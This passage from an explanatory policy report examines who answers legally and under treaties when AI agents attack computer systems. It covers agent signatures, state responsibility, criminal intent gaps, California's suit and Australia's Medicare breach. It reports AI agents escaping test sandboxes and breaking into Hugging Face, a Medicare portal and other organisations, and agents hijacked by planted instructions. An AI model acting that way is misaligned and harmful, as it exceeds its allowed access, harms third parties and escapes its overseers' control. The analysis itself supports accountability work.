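The site would also block about 490,000 automated requests, most of them probably harmless, such as those from small search engines and researchers' scripts. Attackers' requests would be overrepresented among those that got through, because attackers would try hardest to imitate people. Meunier and Major warn against inferring anything about a sender from a missing signature.

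A site can avoid this problem by requiring identification for certain actions, whoever performs them. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on uses with a large effect on the world, such as big payments and contacting people, and leaving ordinary access open to agents without identifiers. This would make some fraud harder, but it would not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in a page open to everyone.

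The value of a signature to investigators depends on how the attacker works:

| How the agent attacks | What the site sees | Where the signature leads |
|---|---|---|
| With its operator's own key | A valid signature | The operator, if someone checked its identity |
| With a stolen key | A valid signature | The key's owner, who is a victim |
| After an outsider hijacks it | A valid signature | Its operator, who is also a victim |
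| While posing as a person | An unsigned request | Nowhere |

Signatures might have done little to help trace the attack on Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had signed everything that left its network. The requests that Hugging Face rejected as bots on 10 July already came from a recognisable OpenAI server. The break-in itself came from a Modal customer's hijacked application, so any signature would probably have pointed to that customer.

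Requiring the account holder's signature on every upload might have helped more, because the exposed credentials that the agents used would not have been enough without the signing keys. The protection would have depended on users keeping their signing keys safer than their other credentials. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from attackers, but even a well-protected key may not help if an intruder takes over the machine that holds it and uses that machine to sign requests.

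Open-weight models pose a different problem because only the operator can register the agent. Most people who run their own models are not attackers, and strict rules would lock them out or force them to use a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing identifiers through an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for HTTPS. But if an identifier takes only seconds to get, an attacker can get a new one for every attack. The service could prevent this by checking each person's identity, but honest hobbyists would then lose their anonymity.

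### Traceable but anonymous

Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that losing anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. South and colleagues add that an identity provider could track which services a person's agents use. One solution is a trusted intermediary that knows who is behind each agent and reveals it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation. But the intermediary would become a target for hackers, and a government could demand the names.

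China has built a national system that divides the knowledge of who owns an agent between two agencies. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for organisations that run parts of the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The Ministry of Public Security knows a person's identity but not which agents they have, while the State Information Center knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to but not who holds that pseudonym. Businesses that deal with the agent learn neither the person's identity nor the pseudonym. To identify the person, an authority must obtain information from both agencies.

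The builders scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. They acknowledge that the separation is organisational, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. They also note that the system may identify a front man instead of the person responsible.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The draft would let a site separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic, and limit how much it accepts, without linking a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and Meunier and Major's at its July meeting. An anonymous credential may be all a news site needs to stop bots from overloading it, but it would not help investigators identify the sender after a break-in.

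## Who answers in law for what an agent does?

An identifier or a provider's records may lead investigators to an agent's operator, but the operator isn't always the one legally responsible for the attack. An intelligence officer acts for a state. A company may never have wanted its agent to attack, and the owner of a hijacked agent is also a victim. International law determines when a state is responsible, and domestic law whether a person or company has committed a crime or must pay for the damage.

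### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act if the act counts as the state's own and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers also call the first condition attribution. They can know who ran an agent and still disagree about whether that person acted for a state.

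An act can count as a state's own in three main ways:

- **State organs (Articles 4 and 7).** A state answers for its army, police and intelligence agencies, even when their members exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
- **Instruction, direction or control (Article 8).** A state answers for private people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control.
- **Later adoption (Article 11).** A state answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, because Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it.

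Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would answer for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that even selecting targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet this test. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including its support for the rebels.

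In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test to organised armed groups. It required only "overall control", meaning that the state supports the group and helps plan its activities. For individuals, it still required specific instructions. The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007, so effective control is the prevailing rule. Critics object that this rule lets states avoid responsibility by leaving the details to their proxies.

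A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the same court held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states is called due diligence.

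The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies all these rules to computer networks. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and it is not legally binding. Governments dispute parts of it, and some doubt that due diligence is a binding duty online. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN listed due diligence only as a voluntary norm.

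### Four agents under the international rules

| Whose agent attacks | Does a state answer for the attack? | What lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency's | Yes, if the attack breaches international law | Which intrusions are breaches |
| Hired criminals' | Only if the state instructed them or controlled the operation | How much control is enough |
| A company's, exceeding its task | No, but the company's home state may have failed in due diligence | What that state should have known and done |
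| One that an outsider has hijacked | Yes, if the hijacker acted for a state | What the owner's state should have done |

If an intelligence agency's AI agent shuts down a foreign hospital, the state can be held responsible without proof that an officer chose the hospital. Nayak and colleagues argue that Article 4 applies whether a person or a machine carried out the action. The agent might have been instructed to disrupt a military network and moved into the hospital's systems without instruction. A state answers for a soldier who disobeys orders, and it would be odd if it were less responsible for software that departed from its instructions. The state could plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, but that plea fails if it accepted the risk.

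Lawyers are more likely to disagree about whether the act broke international law. The Tallinn experts agreed that peacetime spying does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. An agent that only copies documents may therefore not violate it. Some governments, including France, hold that breaking into another state's systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept that there is a separate rule against this.

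Hired criminals are the hardest case. Suppose a state pays a gang, gives it an agent and asks for disruption in a neighbouring country, and the agent picks a water company. The state would be responsible if it had named the water company. Otherwise, the victim must prove that the state had effective control over an operation whose target neither the state nor the gang chose. Nayak and colleagues conclude that autonomy does not change the Article 8 analysis. The test itself is the same, but it is harder to satisfy because a sponsor can now leave more of the details to software.

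The looser *Tadić* test might not help either, because it covers organised groups, and one criminal with a dozen agents isn't one. A victim would still need evidence of specific instructions. That evidence may exist more often for agents than for human proxies, because a harness contains written instructions, but investigators first have to obtain the files.

When a company's agent exceeds its task and attacks, the company's home state is not legally responsible just because the company is based there. The victim's government would have to show that the home state knew or should have known of the attack and failed to take feasible steps to stop it. A state can hardly stop an hour-long attack that the company itself discovers only weeks later. The Tallinn experts also limited this duty of due diligence to operations with serious consequences, and most of them rejected a general duty to monitor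 networks in advance. The incidents of 2026 make it harder for governments to claim that they could not have foreseen the danger, but lawyers disagree about whether due diligence requires states to regulate AI companies.

Responsibility for what a hijacked agent does depends on the hijacker's position. If a foreign intelligence officer planted the text that misled an accounting firm's agent, the officer's state is responsible. The firm's state must act once it knows of the attack, for example by ordering a hosting company to disconnect the agent. If the hijacked agent belonged to an army, the victim might wrongly blame that army's state. The Tallinn experts thought that tracing an attack to a government's computers was usually not enough evidence to attribute it to that government.

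Even a clear answer may have little effect, because no international court can automatically hear such a dispute. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have publicly attributed to states, including NotPetya, and found almost no legal consequences or compensation.

### Crimes that require intent

Domestic criminal courts can punish people and companies, but most computer crimes require intent. Intent is easy to show when an operator orders an agent to break in or an outsider hijacks one, but much harder to show when an agent attacks on its own initiative.

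The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that the Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it tested a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some internet access. But in the wording they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

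Their main precedent has the same limitation. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose worm had caused damage he did not intend. But Morris intended the worm to enter other people's computers, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. A prosecutor could cite the alerts OpenAI received beforehand, although knowing that agents might escape falls short of intending a break-in. As of August 2026, when Cohen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on how to measure intent in such a case. In June, President Trump had ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

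British law leaves a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, so someone who carelessly releases a dangerous agent may not have committed it. A defender who deliberately follows an agent into another company's computers could commit the offence, because the law may not distinguish defensive break-ins from offensive ones.

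Criminals could try to exploit the gap by telling an agent to make money and never asking how. Courts can often treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must prove that the operator suspected what the agent was doing.

### Claims that don't require intent

A victim suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable damage. What OpenAI's staff learned in June about agents leaving their sandboxes would help show that the damage was foreseeable. But a break-in often causes only financial loss, and American and British courts tend to restrict negligence claims for that. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some victims to sue, but not for negligent software design.

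Product liability makes a supplier pay for damage from a defective product, in many cases without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a suit over ChatGPT's effects on consumers that includes two product-liability claims and two negligence claims. A new EU directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so a company could not use it to recover business losses. Product liability is also hard to apply to the July attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold.

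In the Lyon case, a criminal hijacked an accounting firm's agent and stole a furniture maker's customer list. Several parties may share the loss. Suppose it is €100,000, and a court decides that the furniture maker was 20 percent at fault because it gave the firm's account too much access. The furniture maker could then recover €80,000. In many legal systems, it could claim all of that from the firm if the firm was careless about what its agent could read. The firm would have to recover the criminal's share from the criminal, whom nobody has found, so it may bear most of the loss itself.

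### California's suit against OpenAI

California has chosen claims that avoid the problem of intent. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

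Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community as a whole, such as pollution. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that the company's safety promises misled the public.

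The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

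California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money that people lost and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants the company to give up profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court counted each of a million misled users, they would total $2.5 billion. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than a penalty of either size.

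The case is at an early stage, and no court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has focused on changing its laws. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Another agency, Services Australia, runs a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent then broke into that portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

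OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

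In September, Australian Prime Minister Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution. But Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties.

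On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended a break-in. Australia already uses this approach for foreign bribery. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties on AI companies and enforce rapid incident reporting, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

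None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and the new offence is only an option for officials to explore. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that company leaders need to face criminal liability themselves, because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter.

### Draft liability rules in the US Congress

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover agents that exceed their tasks. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without proving that the developer wanted the attack. As of 4 December 2026, the act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which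 would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

A rule that targets developers has an advantage when the developer is also the operator, as OpenAI was. When another company runs the agent, the developer may not know what access the agent has. In the Lyon case, the accounting firm would have less reason to be careful if only the developer had to pay, while holding only the firm liable would give the developer less reason to make models that resist planted instructions.

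### Does autonomy open a gap?

Some people think autonomy changes nothing about responsibility. In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner, who works for the security company Trend Micro, compares an escaped agent to a bank's fraud detector that freezes every customer's account overnight. Nobody would excuse the bank because the software acted by itself. Werner argues that a company that builds an autonomous system, loosens its safeguards and fails to contain it is accountable for each of those choices.

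Others see a gap in the law. Mishcon de Reya points out that there is no offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes a related argument that autonomous weapons can cause serious harm even when no individual had the intent that a war crime requires. She proposes "war torts", under which the state that used the weapon would pay.

Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates the branches of law. Werner's argument works well for compensation, where a company can be liable for carelessness, and for an intelligence agency's agent, where the state answers regardless of who chose the target. It works less well for crimes that require intent, because a company may loosen safeguards unwisely without intending to break into anyone's computer. Mishcon de Reya adds that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to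 claim it could not have foreseen the consequences. That would help a negligence claim, but foreseeing a risk is not the same as intending the result.

Victims can't sue over attacks they don't know about, and this practical gap may matter as much as the legal one. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. A strict liability rule could discourage companies from coming forward, unless the penalty for hiding an incident is worse than the consequences of admitting it. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for companies that report promptly and considering mandatory reporting.

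### Treating states like online platforms

In October 2026 Nayak and colleagues proposed that states deploying autonomous cyber weapons should have duties similar to those of large online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, these platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create and submit to independent audits. The states have no equivalent duties. The proposal would require an expert review of each weapon and approval by the legislature before a state deploys one that might attack civilian targets. It also includes draft treaty language that would make the state responsible for the weapon's autonomous actions, even if no person chose the target.

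To judge whether a state has enough control, Nayak and colleagues score each weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it and can override it, how much time there is to intervene, and how well outsiders can audit it. The total is a weighted average:

0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

NotPetya scores 0.20, 0.15, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.35, for an overall score of about 0.23. The overall score a weapon needs to pass rises with the probability that its most civilian-looking target really is civilian. The threshold is 0.875 when that probability is 85 percent, and 0.98 for a hospital or water supply. All eleven operations fall far short, with the highest scoring 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91, enough to pass only the lower threshold.

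The numbers are much less certain than they look. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights and scores as illustrations. When they had one AI model score the same cases in three runs, all eleven operations again scored far below the threshold each time, but the imaginary system also missed it, with only 0.80 to 0.82. The choice of cases is also questionable. Most of the eleven involved conventional malware with no AI model. One, the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon, relied heavily on hackers typing commands by hand, yet the paper excludes another espionage campaign because people directed it.

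The treaty language could also weaken existing law. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. The treaty language would excuse a state whose weapon passed the control test but then acted outside its programmed limits, so it could release the state from responsibility for the drift that makes agents dangerous.

The proposal does not cover companies or independent criminals, so it would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. It also assumes that investigators have already traced an attack to a state. Nayak and colleagues do not settle what evidence should be enough, but they argue that a state should not have to answer an accusation based on secret evidence that it cannot test.

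## What can treaties do about attacking agents, and where do they fail?

Liability rules apply after an attack, but states could also agree in advance not to launch certain attacks, as they have agreed not to use chemical weapons. For such a ban to work, the parties must define what they have banned, detect breaches, attribute them, and impose a consequence that outweighs the gain, all of which AI agents make harder.

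### What a working ban needs

A ban on agents that attack networks would need a definition that excludes agents used to defend them. A company that runs the CyberStrikeAI harness against its own network uses the same files as a criminal who runs it against someone else's, and the files don't show whether the person running them has permission.

A treaty can avoid having to define an agent by banning attacks on certain targets, whatever tool is used. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to push for limits on autonomous cyber weapons, including red lines around hospitals, other civilian critical infrastructure and the systems that control nuclear weapons. But such a treaty permits everything it doesn't list, and the list would almost certainly leave out espionage, which most large states practise.

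Breaches are also easier to detect if a treaty bans attacks on certain targets rather than the agents themselves. Inspectors can't confirm that a state has no attacking agents, because anyone can copy software without leaving a trace. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, so a state could delete one copy in front of the inspectors and keep another. It would also have good reason to refuse inspections, since anyone who examined its attack tools would learn which software flaws the tools exploit and could get those flaws repaired. Detecting an attack that shuts down a hospital doesn't require inspectors, because the staff notice when the computers stop, though they may not notice a theft of data.

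A treaty does not make it easier to trace an agent to its sponsor, and the evidence has to convince other governments as well as the victim's government. A state whose best evidence comes from a spy may prefer to leave its accusation unproven rather than expose the spy.

Many attackers don't work for a government. Treaties bind states, so a criminal gang can't breach one. At most, its home state breaches a duty to outlaw and prosecute what the gang does. The operator of the BOSSAI agents worked from Taiwan, which is not a UN member and in practice can't join UN treaties.

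A state that has promised in a treaty to spare hospitals can still attack one by accident. Even if it instructs its agent to avoid them, the agent may mistake a hospital's server for a military one. If the treaty excuses accidents, every state caught attacking a hospital will blame its agent. But if the treaty punishes accidents like deliberate attacks, a state that discovers its agent's mistake has a reason to keep quiet while the damage spreads.

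One compromise would hold the state responsible for the damage either way but reduce the penalty if it warned the victim promptly. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. States already have a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents. They practised using it in simulations in March 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025).

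### How large the penalty must be

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions combine. A state is considering an attack that would breach a treaty. The probability that anyone detects the breach is 0.8. If someone does, the probability that investigators convincingly attribute it to this state is 0.3. If they do, the probability that the other parties punish it is 0.5. The probability of punishment is therefore:

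0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12

On average the state pays 12 percent of the penalty. If it cares only about gains and losses, it will attack unless the penalty is more than about 8.3 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.12). Deterring an attack worth $100 million would require a penalty of more than $833 million.

| Change | Detected | Attributed | Punished | Joint probability | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
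| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 8.3 × gain |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 6.7 × gain |
| Attribution doubles | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 4.2 × gain |
| Attribution triples | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.8 × gain |

Perfect detection helps only a little, because most breaches already come to light. Doubling the chance of attribution halves the penalty needed to deter a breach. Better attribution may help even more than that, since governments are more willing to punish when the evidence is good. If it also raised the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.7, the joint probability of detection, attribution and punishment would be about 0.34, and the penalty would need to be about three times the gain.

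Wrong accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose false flags give a state that complies with the treaty a 0.03 chance of being punished. Breaching the treaty then adds only 0.09 to that chance, so to deter a breach, the penalty must exceed 11 times the gain from it.

Agents also increase the attacker's gain by making attacks cheaper. If an attack brings in $10 million and costs $8 million in skilled labour, the gain is $2 million and a penalty of about $17 million deters it. If agents cut the cost to $1 million, the gain rises to $9 million and the penalty must exceed $75 million, even if attribution gets no harder.

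Penalties can encourage precautions against accidents, though they can't deter the accidents themselves. Suppose better safeguards would reduce the probability of an accidental breach from 10 to 2 percent. With the original 0.12 chance of punishment, the safeguards would lower the state's expected penalty by 0.08 × 0.12, or just under 1 percent, of the full penalty. A state that considers nothing but the penalty would spend $1 million on the safeguards only if the full penalty were above about $104 million.

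### Treaties against computer crime

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, adopted in November 2001 and in force since July 2004, requires its members to criminalise certain acts, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. These include intentionally entering a computer system without permission, and making or selling tools designed mainly for such crimes, with an exception for authorised testing. The convention therefore distinguishes attack tools from defensive ones partly by their owner's intent, which a court can examine after an arrest but an arms inspector can't. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, not including Russia or China.

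The convention would help in the invented Antwerp case, where an agent on a Finnish server stole a freight company's customer records. Belgium, Finland and the United States are all parties, and each must maintain a 24-hour contact point. Belgian police could ask Finland to preserve the server's disk and, if the model's provider is American, ask the United States to preserve its logs. The data would have to be kept for at least 60 days to give the police time to request it formally. But a party may refuse a request that it believes would harm its security or other essential interests. Russia is not a party, so the convention would not have required it to help if the server had been there.

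The UN Convention against Cybercrime could extend such cooperation to countries outside the Budapest system. It covers hacking, fraud and some other crimes, and the sharing of electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and states can sign it until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. It takes effect once 40 states ratify it. As of 4 December 2026, 96 had signed but only three had ratified (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and India signed between June and September (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed.

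Russia initiated the convention and plans to submit it to its parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony, has already opted out of the clause that lets another party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Such opt-outs are common in UN treaties, and a party that uses one is unlikely to face a court if it breaks its commitments.

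Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, note that the UN convention isn't tied to any particular technology, so it can apply to crimes that people commit with AI. The Budapest Convention is similar. But both define hacking as an intentional act, so, like domestic law, they leave a gap when a company's agent breaks into a system without being told to.

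Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol to the existing convention. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. It also proposes possible liability for companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services and should have known that criminals were using them. Such liability might extend to a careless hosting company whose server runs an attacking agent. Russia proposes a much longer list of offences, including the criminal use of AI and a catch-all for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm. Anjum and Abdalla object that states have not yet tested the convention, and warn about its effects on privacy, free expression and fair trials.

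The EU, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. Britain wants states to ask first whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Break-ins that no person intended would probably meet both conditions. But the Chinese and Russian proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe mostly concern deliberate crime and online content, so they would not cover such break-ins.

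### Eleven norms and a permanent forum

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. The General Assembly welcomed their report without a vote, as UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts. The norms ask states to:

1. cooperate to make computer networks more stable and secure;
2. consider all relevant information, including how hard attribution is, before responding to an incident;
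3. not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations;
4. help one another to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of networks;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
6. not damage other states' critical infrastructure;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. answer requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
9. secure supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
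10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
11. not attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents.

In 2021 another group of United Nations experts explained what the norms mean in practice. A state that learns of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it, but the group doesn't expect states to monitor all online activity. A state that is notified of an attack by another state should acknowledge the notice, and doing so doesn't mean it accepts the accusation. This procedure suits a campaign that lasts for weeks, but an agent can finish its attack before anyone has written the notice.

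The norm on critical infrastructure concerns activity that "intentionally damages" such systems "or otherwise impairs" their use, so states could argue over whether it covers an agent that disrupted a hospital by mistake. The norm applies only to activity that already violates international law, and each state decides which of its own systems are critical.

Since 2026, states have discussed the norms in a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism. It runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary each year and a review conference at the end, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. Its first full plenary took place from 20 to 24 July 2026, the same week that OpenAI admitted its agents had attacked Hugging Face. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that states described AI as a way to find flaws automatically, speed up attacks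 and help attackers with few resources. They also raised the use of proxies to hide state involvement. But there were calls to avoid duplicating the UN's other talks on governing AI, and doing so could split the topic of attacking agents between two sets of negotiators.

States disagree about whether to turn the norms into law. Russia, Iran and their allies used the previous UN working group to push for a binding treaty, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation* reports that several speakers at the new forum's first session, in March 2026, wanted to carry out the existing norms before negotiating new ones. The working group's 2025 report reaffirmed the eleven norms and recognised that states could add others over time.

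EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that a permanent forum lacks the deadlines that forced earlier groups to agree. The mechanism's working groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, is working with Egypt to lead the group on new threats to critical infrastructure.

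### Autonomous weapons and export controls

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. A group of experts had until 2026 to draft elements of an agreement, but no treaty on such weapons is in force. The group's drafts describe a weapon combined with technology that can select and engage a target without a person intervening. That wording could cover the software that aims a drone. It probably doesn't cover an agent that encrypts a hospital's records, even if patients die as a result, because the talks concern weapons that apply physical force. A treaty from these talks would therefore not cover most attacking agents unless states widened its scope.

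Export controls already cover some attack software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China or Israel, to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. It is not a treaty, and each member decides which exports to license. In 2013 the members agreed to control systems built to create, direct or deliver "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. Security researchers complained that this would restrict ordinary exchanges about software flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to incidents.

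A company that sells a ready-made attack agent to a foreign government might need a licence under these rules. But the rules exempt software in the public domain, so they do little about a free harness like PentAGI or an open-weight model. Russia's membership also makes it hard to add controls, because the members decide by consensus. A single country can act faster. When the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models in 2026, Anthropic could comply because the models ran on computers it controlled. A government can't use such an order to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

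### What inspectors could count

States have managed to inspect some of their most dangerous weapons, but under conditions that are mostly missing for agents.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Attacking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Toxic chemicals in quantity | A model, a harness and a computer |
| Making more | Needs reactors or enrichment plants | Needs chemicals and equipment | Needs only a copy of the files |
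| Peaceful use | Electricity | Medicines, plastics, pesticides | Security testing |
| What inspectors can measure | Weight and purity of the material | Stocks, and what a plant makes | Large data centres, but not copies |
| What inspection may reveal | Weapon designs, unless procedures hide them | Trade secrets, unless procedures hide them | The flaws that make the tool work |

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state needs for a first bomb. Its inspectors weigh nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, so they have a good chance of noticing if that much disappears. Similar checks would not reveal the theft of a model that powers an attacking agent, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place.

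The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can deal with materials that have peaceful uses. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of a nerve agent may be developing an antidote, but that purpose would not explain a 50-tonne stockpile. The parties declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of it under inspection by July 2023. Inspectors could not judge the purpose of software by its quantity, because one copy of an AI agent can attack as many targets as its owner has computers to run it on.

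Even good inspection doesn't guarantee a serious penalty. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. The other parties imposed only a mild penalty in 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation that runs the treaty.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to agents, because bacteria can multiply from a tiny sample and research on vaccines resembles research on weapons. The 1972 treaty that bans them has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

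### Verifying computing power instead of attacks

Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and few companies can make. The data centres that house these chips use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Several researchers have therefore proposed verifying how states train models rather than how they use them.

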